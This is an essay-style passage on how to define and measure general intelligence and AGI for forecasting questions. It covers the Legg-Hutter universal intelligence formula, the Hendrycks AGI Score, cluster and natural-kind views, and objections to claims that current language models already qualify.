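Both theories can produce the same correlations at a single moment, so researchers have to follow people over time to tell them apart. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them an average of about a year and a half later. Mutualism fitted the data better than g theory or investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary.

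Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times. They also simulated similar data and found that their method could have favoured the rival theories if those had been true. This is decent evidence that the two abilities help each other. It's much weaker evidence that mutualism explains the whole positive manifold, since both studies covered only vocabulary and reasoning, and neither was a randomised experiment.

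An IQ score is still useful if mutualism is true, because it summarises and predicts the same things. Mutualism also fits Boyd's theory of kinds, which allows some properties in a cluster to favour others directly. But it weakens the inference from people to machines. If human abilities correlate because of how children develop, an AI system trained quite differently might not show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) extends the dispute over g to AI systems, where researchers can test for the pattern directly.

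### Legg and Hutter's formula

Nobody can simply give a machine an IQ, because an IQ is a position within a population. Test makers set the average at 100, so it would still be 100 if everyone improved equally. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could place a person, a dog and a chess program. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

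To make this precise, they describe every task as an exchange in which the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In their Two Coins Game, the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

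An agent's universal intelligence is its performance in every such environment, added up with weights:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
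- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, and IQ tests reward that answer, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

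As a toy example, suppose only three environments exist. A lever game that rewards the agent for pulling the left lever takes 3 bits to describe, the Two Coins Game takes 5 and chess takes 10. Real programs would be far longer. The three environments have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A simple learning agent gets 0.9 of the possible reward in the lever game, 0.5 in the Two Coins Game and none in chess. A chess program wins every game of chess and can do nothing else.

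Υ(learner) = 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 + 0/1024 ≈ 0.128

Υ(chess program) = 0/8 + 0/32 + 1/1024 ≈ 0.001

The learner scores about 130 times as high. Legg and Hutter want this result, since they regard Deep Blue as too narrow to have general intelligence.

### Problems with the formula

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that someone has to choose. If that machine had chess built in as a basic instruction, chess might take 2 bits to describe, the lever game 6 and the coins 8. The learner would then score about 0.016 and the chess program 0.25, which reverses their order.

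Switching reference machines lengthens any description by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so the eight-bit difference for chess here changes its weight by a factor of 256. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, and they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

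Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. No program can calculate it for every input, because there is no general way to know whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print that input. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though in practice they can check only for particular patterns. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone might build a system that passes a fixed list of AGI tests without being generally intelligent.

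Researchers can estimate the score by running an agent in a large sample of generated environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical version, and AGI Society lists an "Anytime Universal Intelligence Test" by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe among the proposed tests of general intelligence. Any such estimate also depends on how researchers choose the sample and the substitute.

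It is also unclear why simple environments should count for so much more. Medicine would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so becoming an excellent doctor would add almost nothing to an agent's score unless the skill carried over to simpler tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

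The main problem for forecasters is that nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms. The formula gives a scale from trivial agents to a theoretically perfect one, but without a known human score it can't yet supply the threshold for a question about human-level AI.

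### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by comparison with humans, as an AI system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists derived from factor analyses of people's test scores, and divides the list into ten domains worth 10% each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current systems.

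| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
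| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test. This is a higher bar than having a degree, since many graduates would presumably fall short on calculus alone. They don't count physical skills or job-specific knowledge.

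Each domain is divided into smaller abilities that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction counts for 4%, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs for 2% each, and planning and adaptation for 1% each. The adaptation score depends on tasks such as a card-sorting test, in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from simple feedback. GPT-5 received no credit for adaptation and half credit for induction. Graders have no fixed set of questions, so they apply the descriptions by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

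That flexibility is partly a defence against training to the test. In 2007 Legg and Hutter objected to measuring machines with human psychological tests, because a computer with a collection of programs for answering IQ questions could be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

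In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the newest official total was for a model from 2025. Later systems have probably closed some of the gaps. According to AGI Society, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether agents can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% when software around the model preserved its reasoning between requests, and graders would have to decide whether that software is part of the system.

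### Three systems with the same total

Suppose a forecasting question resolves "yes" when a system reaches a total score of 80%, and three hypothetical systems do so on the same day. The table shows their domain scores as percentages of full marks, along with two other ways of combining those scores.

| System | Domain scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in all ten | 80% | 80% | 80% |
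| B | 100% in eight, 0% in memory storage and visual processing | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 100% in six, 50% in working memory, memory retrieval, auditory processing and speed | 80% | 76% | 50% |

A company that wanted an assistant for a year would soon notice the differences between these three systems. System A makes some mistakes at everything but gets to know the clients. System B drafts contracts perfectly but can't read a chart and forgets overnight what it learned that day. System C learns and sees well but is slow and sometimes misremembers facts. B might be the best choice for answering separate written questions. A single threshold should treat the three alike only if the person asking doesn't care about these differences, and people who ask about AGI usually do.

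Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% total and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also discuss "capability contortions", such as pasting a huge amount of text into a model's working memory to make up for its inability to learn. They argue, against developers who might accept any workaround that gets the job done, that this one is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

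Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the domain scores. The generalised mean of n scores s₁ to sₙ is

((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains lower the result more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

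This penalises uneven systems but adds arbitrary choices. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the method replaces each zero with a millionth. Replacing it with a thousandth would give about 31%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. That is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

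The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. Other lists of abilities could be reasonable too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten domains to two for a mathematical model of how people and AI affect each other.

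The problems with weights and averages disappear at exactly 100%, because a system can reach that total only with full marks in every domain. The criterion is then sharp, but it requires a system to pass every test on a long list. Keeping a musical beat is worth 1%, so a system that could do everything else would score 99% and not qualify as AGI.

### Useful without being a natural kind

The definitions are still useful. Legg and Hutter argue that a high universal intelligence score would be meaningful whether or not anyone called it intelligence, because an agent would have to do well in most simple environments and many moderately complex ones to get it. Economists treat inflation in a similar way. A consumer price index measures the price of a basket of goods whose contents and weights statisticians choose. The basket isn't a natural kind, but pension rules and pay agreements use the index,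 and forecasters can predict it.

A price index works in a contract because a named agency calculates it by a published method on a fixed schedule. Hendrycks and colleagues have published a method, but it leaves some choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates approaches of this type highly for specifying exactly whom they compare machines with. It counts the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the certification as discretionary choices that need disclosure. It also finds that whether a system passes is unclear if it can do the tasks only when somebody prompts it.

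The "AGI Score" has no official grader either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to make their own estimates, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That may be fine for a research paper, but a forecasting question that resolves on the score would have to name the grader whose score counts, and someone would have to pay that grader to test new models.

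## The view that general intelligence is a cluster of abilities

On the cluster view, general intelligence is a set of abilities, such as reasoning, learning, remembering and using language, plus whatever causes them to occur together. A system is generally intelligent if it has enough of these abilities, and no particular one is required. Anyone who grades a system with the AGI Score has to decide how much a bad memory should count against good mathematics, and on this view some decisions of this kind have no correct answer.

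Most adults clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly does not. A system in between might do expert work in twenty fields one afternoon and remember none of it the next morning. Someone who knew everything about that system could still have no reason to classify it as generally intelligent rather than not. The same can be true of whether two partly separated bird populations are one species or two.

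The view could turn out to be wrong in two ways. Researchers might find one property that all generally intelligent things share and nothing else has, as chemists did with gold. Or they might find that nothing holds the abilities together, so that "general intelligence" is only a name for a list of them. So far, the view's defenders have had more trouble with the second possibility.

### IQ as the cluster and g as the mechanism

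Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, built a cluster model of human intelligence and then argued against it. He tried one because people with the same IQ can differ in their abilities and in the causes of their scores. Suppose two people both score 65. One has phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which an amino acid from food builds up in the blood and brain without a special diet. The other had a head injury as a child and missed years of school. One may be worse at arithmetic and the other at vocabulary, so no single ability or cause is necessary for a score of 65.

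In Serpico's model, IQ represents the cluster. The cluster's properties include a person's results on each part of an IQ test, the mental processes that produce those results, and biological features such as genes. The g factor is the mechanism that holds these properties together, and it works differently in different people. Intelligence is the kind, and every human being is a member.

Serpico's main objection to this model is that nobody has shown that g is a mechanism. Boyd's theory requires causes but doesn't identify them, so psychologists would have to find them by research. Correlations alone don't show what produces them. One psychologist Serpico cites describes g as a mixture of many processes that change as a person develops. If that is right, Serpico concludes, IQ sums up a mere set of properties, and general intelligence is not a natural kind.

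Serpico would rather study the separate processes. A biologist can measure how fast animals flee from predators and rank them, but it would be odd to look for genes for "escape velocity" instead of genes for the traits that make an animal fast. Serpico also quotes van der Maas, whose mutualism model explains test scores without g. Van der Maas and two colleagues wrote, as a comparison, that there are no genes "for health" and that health has no location in the body.

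The comparison with health suggests a reply to Serpico. Health has no single cause, but its parts support one another. People who sleep well find it easier to exercise, and exercise helps them sleep. Boyd's second clause allows for clusters like this, in which some properties favour others directly. Serpico's argument therefore works against a cluster held together by g, but much less against abilities that help each other grow, as vocabulary and reasoning seem to do in the studies by Kievit's teams. Serpico himself concludes only that it is unnecessary to treat intelligence as a kind.

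Whatever holds human abilities together may not exist in machines. Suppose an AI system had every ability on a psychologist's list because its developers had trained each one separately. If the definition of general intelligence includes the human mechanism, the system is not generally intelligent. If only the abilities count, the system qualifies, but people have less reason to expect the next system with half the abilities to have the other half. Boyd would leave the choice between these definitions to scientific theory, and theories of machine intelligence don't yet settle it.

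### Abilities that last

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies Boyd's theory to AI systems. He asks whether one system's abilities stay together over time and under strain, so he doesn't need to compare a population. He keeps the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but reweights them and adds tests of stability.

His weights depend on what he calls causal centrality. An ability is central if others depend on it, if losing it damages others, or if improving it makes the whole system more stable. The best way to measure this would be to weaken one ability and see which others fail. Researchers can't ethically do that to people, and few have the access to do it to a commercial AI model, so Reynolds starts with a formula:

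wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + μs̃ᵢ, with λ + μ = 1

- wᵢ is the weight of domain i.
- g̃ᵢ is the domain's loading on the human g factor, rescaled so that the ten loadings add up to 1.
- s̃ᵢ is an estimate, rescaled in the same way, of how much other abilities depend on it.
- λ sets how much the loadings count. Reynolds would try values from 0.6 to 0.9 and report how much the score changes.

In his example, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, working memory gets 12%, and reading and writing together get 12%. Visual and auditory processing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval get 7% each, and speed gets 6%.

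Reynolds objects that equal weights overrate a system that can't retain anything, yet he lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%. Applied to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which included a zero for storage, his weights raise the total from 57% to 64%. A likely cause is his use of g loadings, which describe how people's scores vary together, not how much damage the loss of an ability would do. Reynolds acknowledges this limitation and offers the weights as a starting point for revision.

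The stability tests deal with memory more directly. Reynolds proposes three measures, each running from 0 to 1. An imaginary office assistant shows how they work.

**Profile stability** measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. Testers score the system in all ten domains, then test it again after a delay, with its search tools switched off, or with reworded questions. For each change, they calculate the correlation between the old and new scores, then average the correlations. If the average is r, the measure is (1 + r)/2, so an average of 0.8 gives 0.9. A system whose scores all fell by half would still get 1, so Reynolds also reports how far the average score fell.

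**Durable learning** measures whether the system remembers what it learns. Testers teach the system new facts and procedures, check that it has learned them, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If it keeps 30%, then 20%, then 10% of its original score, its durable learning score is the average of the three, 0.2.

**Error decay** measures whether the system improves with feedback. The system gets five attempts at hard tasks, and testers tell it when it is wrong. The measure is I × (1 − B), where I is the proportion by which the error rate fell from the first attempt to the last, and B is the share of changes between attempts that raised the error rate. If the error rate goes from 80% to 50%, 30%, 15% and 8%, then I is 0.9, B is 0, and the measure is 0.9.

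Reynolds combines the measures with a geometric mean. For this assistant, which has the same three values as the system in his own example, the result is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.545

The ordinary average would be 0.67. Reynolds prefers the lower figure because he thinks strength in one type of stability can't fully make up for weakness in another. All these numbers are illustrative. He tested no system, and he says researchers need results from many models before anyone can say what counts as a good score.

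The geometric mean also fits poorly with the cluster view. If the assistant remembered nothing, its composite would fall to about 0.01, however well it did on the other measures. Durable learning would in practice become a necessary condition, but on the cluster view no single ability is supposed to be necessary. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an IQ test two years later. He would have done very badly on Reynolds' test of durable learning, but few people would deny that he had general intelligence.

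Reynolds makes predictions that could prove him wrong. One is that, among models with equal reasoning scores on the first day, those with poor durable learning will do much worse on new reasoning problems after 72 hours. This prediction will probably fail for ordinary language models, because their weights stay fixed between sessions and a three-day wait should not affect how they handle a new problem. A project lasting several days would be a fairer test, because the system would have to build on its earlier work.

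He also suggests weakening the tools around a system to find out whether they extend an ability or replace a missing one. Under his example thresholds, a drop of more than 30 points suggests replacement. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 without the software that preserved its reasoning between requests, so that figure alone suggests the software replaced a missing ability. A critic could answer that people would also do badly if someone kept erasing their train of thought.

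### The claim that current systems qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a February comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that large language models are already generally intelligent. According to extracts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but say that people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which are not.

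It is consistent to say that general intelligence has no exact threshold and that current models have it. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a man tall, but a man of two metres is tall. Likewise, the lack of an exact threshold for general intelligence doesn't matter if current models are far enough past any reasonable one.

Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence requires enough breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. They use clear cases to judge how much is enough. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their evidence as a series of increasingly demanding levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, researchers at the same university found that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than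 they chose the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached both levels. They don't require the superhuman level above these, which involves revolutionary discoveries, because few people reach it either.

Their account resembles Wittgenstein's treatment of games more than Boyd's treatment of species, because it names abilities and clear cases but no cause that keeps the abilities together. A commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) took up the comparison with games by imagining aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People could argue forever about whether rock-staring is a game, because the category formed before anyone had met anything like it.

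The first two commenters on the same blog post gave opposite answers. One wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years, and the other wrote "No, of course not." The cluster view predicts this kind of disagreement about a borderline case, but the exchange is weak evidence for the view because one commenter could be mistaken, or the two could mean different things by "intelligence".

### Lookup tables and other objections

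The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on both posts, argued that behaviour could never be enough to define intelligence. A large enough lookup table could pass any test of typed behaviour. It would list a good reply to every possible conversation, and the machine would only have to look up the right one, so nobody would call the table intelligent. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces the dispute over behaviour back at least to the philosopher Ned Block.

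If judges could send just one message of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need up to 10,000¹⁰⁰ rows, or 10⁴⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants that nobody could build the table but replies that his point is conceptual.

He is right that if a table could do the tasks without intelligence, then being able to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", Chen and colleagues' starting definition, is not sufficient for intelligence. But such performance can still be evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build the table, so a real system that answers a wide range of new questions must be doing something else.

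Maudlin also argues that good answers are better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine that engineers built to produce them. In the same way, shoppers who can usually recognise fruit at a glance should look harder if they learn that people have been making convincing fakes. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, adds that engineers know how language models work. The models predict the next piece of text, which Vannacci thinks explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence.

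Vannacci's argument is weaker than Maudlin's. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it predicts the next line of a correct proof, and Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, a complete account of a mathematician's nerve cells wouldn't show that she wasn't reasoning. Maudlin's point about fakes is a reason to use harder tests, but not to refuse to count any result. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* argues that sceptics should say what they could observe that would show understanding, beyond fluent and flexible use of a concept in new cases.

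Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press) that it is circular to treat certain signs as evidence of thought when engineers design language models to produce them. He accepts that this matters less for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. The distinction is useful to question writers because a system can impress a judge in conversation without much understanding, but a judge's impression doesn't affect whether code runs.

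Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how we can detect it. Someone resolving a forecasting question mostly needs a way to detect it. The lookup table would be a practical problem only if unintelligent systems actually passed the chosen tests.

Daniel Story's objection, in the comments on Daily Nous, is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. When critics point out that humans can also move around and handle objects, Chen and colleagues reply that demanding a body shows "an anthropocentric bias". Story finds this puzzling, since their own definition is based on humans. He argues that a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still not meet that definition.

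They make several exceptions, though they could reply that "almost all" tasks leaves room for a few. They excuse the lack of a body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the lack of independent goals by comparing models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They excuse slow learning by noting that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. Each case may show that one property is unnecessary, but none shows that a system could lack all of them and still have enough of the abilities in the cluster. Hawking himself had goals and learned from a few examples.

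Biologists can accept many exceptions to a species' typical traits because an animal's parentage usually settles its species. Chen and colleagues have no equivalent of parentage for AI, so they have to judge whether a system is generally intelligent by its abilities alone.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus also accuse them of changing the definition. The three say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of it because developers can train for the tests. They cite medical studies in which models still gave correct answers when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

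The historical part of this argument is only partly convincing. The term has had competing definitions for most of its history, and one that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, Legg and Hutter's, conflicts with their claim that researchers shouldn't judge intelligence by behaviour alone. That definition adds up the rewards an agent earns, so a lookup table that acted just like a person would get the same score.

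They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one study they describe, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. This is a good reason to doubt the models' judgement, but because the difference appeared in their behaviour, a better behavioural test would catch it without examining their internal processes.

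Some of their evidence is now dated. They gave little weight to AI solutions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because obscurity had kept some of those problems unsolved. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946. Their point about reliability is less affected because it doesn't depend on mathematics.

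In the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus mainly questions whether it makes sense to ask if AI has human-level intelligence. He calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so current AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. A system that beats experts at proofs but forgets its colleagues' names can't simply be placed between a calculator and a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, questions the underlying assumption that all intelligent beings fit on one scale from less to more intelligent.

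### What a sharp question asks about

If general intelligence is a cluster of abilities, two of Boyd's clauses make it hard to write forecasting questions about it. According to the eighth, some systems are borderline cases even for someone who knows all the facts. According to the tenth, nobody can make the term much more precise and still name the same natural kind. But the criteria for a yes-or-no question are supposed to give an answer for every system. For borderline systems, the criteria have to supply an answer that the facts about general intelligence don't, so a question with sharp criteria is about a substitute for general intelligence.

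The problem is worse for questions about dates. Suppose that every system before 2025 clearly lacks general intelligence, that every leading system after 2032 clearly has it, and that those in between are borderline. Then AGI did not arrive on any particular day in those eight years. A resolution rule will still produce a date, and a slightly different rule could produce one a year or two earlier or later.

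Question writers can respond by asking two questions, a lenient one with criteria that any generally intelligent system should meet and a strict one with criteria that only a clear case could meet. If forecasters give the lenient question a 90% chance of resolving "yes" by 2035 and the strict one 40%, then the chance of a clear case by 2035 is at least 40%, and the chance of nothing close is at least 10%. In the remaining 50%, the answer may depend on what people mean by AGI, which a single probability would not show.

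Metaculus' "weakly general" and "general" questions work somewhat like this, and in June 2026 their median dates were more than four years apart. The pair is imperfect, because a strict question is useful here only if meeting its criteria is enough to make a system generally intelligent. Manifold traders evidently doubted that it was, since they put a 76% chance on a system meeting the stricter criteria without being AGI.

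Whether it is acceptable to ask about a substitute depends on how people use the answer. Boyd allows that a workable convention is enough when nobody uses a category to explain or predict. Scoring forecasters in a tournament requires only a convention, since they all face the same rule. But someone who reads that AGI will arrive in 2033 probably wants to know what will happen to jobs, science or security. That reader is using the term to make predictions, and a convention may mislead them.

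The law has a similar problem with adulthood, because people mature gradually. Courts use the eighteenth birthday as the threshold anyway, and demographers can forecast how many adults a country will have in 2050. The rule works because age and maturity go together fairly well, and because people understand that the birthday is a convention. It would work much less well if people could reach the threshold early by preparing for it, as AI developers can with a test.

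So the cluster view is a reason to write questions carefully, and it becomes a fatal objection only if test results don't track the other abilities people care about. People can learn about general intelligence even if the concept is vague. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers no formal definition but still draws conclusions from examples. Humans can build moon rockets although their ancestors never had to, so evolution can't have given them that specific skill.

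Naming the substitute for AGI in a forecasting question's title is an easy precaution. "When will an AI system pass these four tests?" and "When will AGI arrive?" could have identical criteria and produce identical scores, but a reader who saw only the headline forecast would be less likely to misunderstand the first.

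## The view that there is no single thing to define, and the questions that would replace AGI

If a sharp question about AGI is really a question about a substitute, forecasters could ask about the substitute directly. Several researchers want to drop the term "AGI", but for different reasons that people often confuse. Some think there is no such property as general intelligence, others think several properties share the name, and still others think the term mixes facts with values so thoroughly that evidence can't settle its meaning. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each has different consequences for writing forecasting questions.

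### Whether general intelligence exists

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. Different problems need different abilities, she argues, and some abilities interfere with one another. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She expects machines to face similar limits and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

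Such trade-offs rule out a mind that is best at everything, but not one that is fairly good at most things, which is all the cluster view needs. Decathletes face trade-offs too, since the muscle that helps them in the shot put slows them over 1,500 metres, but they still beat most people at all ten events. Gopnik's point matters more for systems close to a threshold, because if improving one ability can weaken another, a company's newer model could fail a definition of AGI that its older model met.

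Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Chemists dropped the idea after Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen, which also explained why metals gain weight when they burn. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor wrote that general intelligence likewise "does not refer to anything real", and that a richer scientific frame can better explain what the concept was meant to explain. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she called "When will AGI arrive?" a bad scientific question and a harmful policy one. She would instead ask which cluster of capabilities people and the planet need to flourish and don't already have.

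Vallor's comparison to phlogiston works best against g as a hidden cause of test scores. The mutualism model may explain those scores without g, and Serpico's doubts about treating intelligence as a kind also support her here. But fires kept burning after chemists gave up phlogiston. Likewise, the event a forecaster asks about, such as machines becoming able to do most office jobs, could happen whether or not a single property explains it. The blog 4gravitons replies to Vallor along these lines, treating AGI as a term from economics. The question writer then needs an economic definition and, as with OpenAI's, that definition can depend a lot on wages and laws.

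### Whether it is several things

Claims about AGI are undefined, as opposed to false, until the speaker specifies the tasks, according to Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*. The speaker must state a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how much each task counts, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time, memory and outside tools. The basic score is then

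G(A) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

- A is the system and B is its budget.
- τ is a task, and μ is the distribution of tasks.
- Π is the system's performance on a task, usually from 0 to 1.
- E is the average over tasks drawn from μ.

Suppose one system scores 0.95 on programming tasks and 0.40 on teaching tasks, while another scores 0.70 on both. If programming makes up 80% of the task distribution and teaching the rest, the first system wins by 0.84 to 0.70. If programming makes up 20%, it loses by 0.51 to 0.70. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks by including every computable environment, but the weights still depend on their choice of reference machine.

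Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the task distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI. If the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system fails on 4.9%, moving 0.2% of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails raises its failure rate to 5.1%, and it no longer qualifies. But any pass mark has this effect on candidates who only just pass, and a system that failed on 1% of tasks would still qualify after any shift of less than 4% of the weight.

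Another of his proofs extends a theorem by the logician Henry Rice to show that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program ever crashes, but engineers still test software. Resolving a forecasting question requires judging one system on a sample of tasks, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

The result supports naming the tasks more than abandoning the word. Speed is also relative to a chosen reference point, but drivers can discuss it because they all measure it from the road. People who discuss AGI have no common set of tasks to measure it against.

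In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim under six approaches, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the approach based on task performance supported it. The claim failed under a scheme of capability levels, a psychological profile of abilities, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. The economic approach was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last approach does not give yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and newer systems might change some of the verdicts. But three of the best-known definitions seem to measure different quantities, as he says, and measuring one more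 precisely won't bring it closer to the others.

Pluralists about species recommend using several narrower terms. A forecasting platform can apply the same approach by running a separate question for each definition of AGI.

### Whether evidence could settle the word

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People dispute the proper use of these concepts endlessly, and not because they are confused. One person calls a country democratic because it holds fair elections, while another disagrees because the rich have far more influence than the poor. They may agree on every fact about the country, but calling it a democracy is also praise, and they disagree about what deserves the praise.

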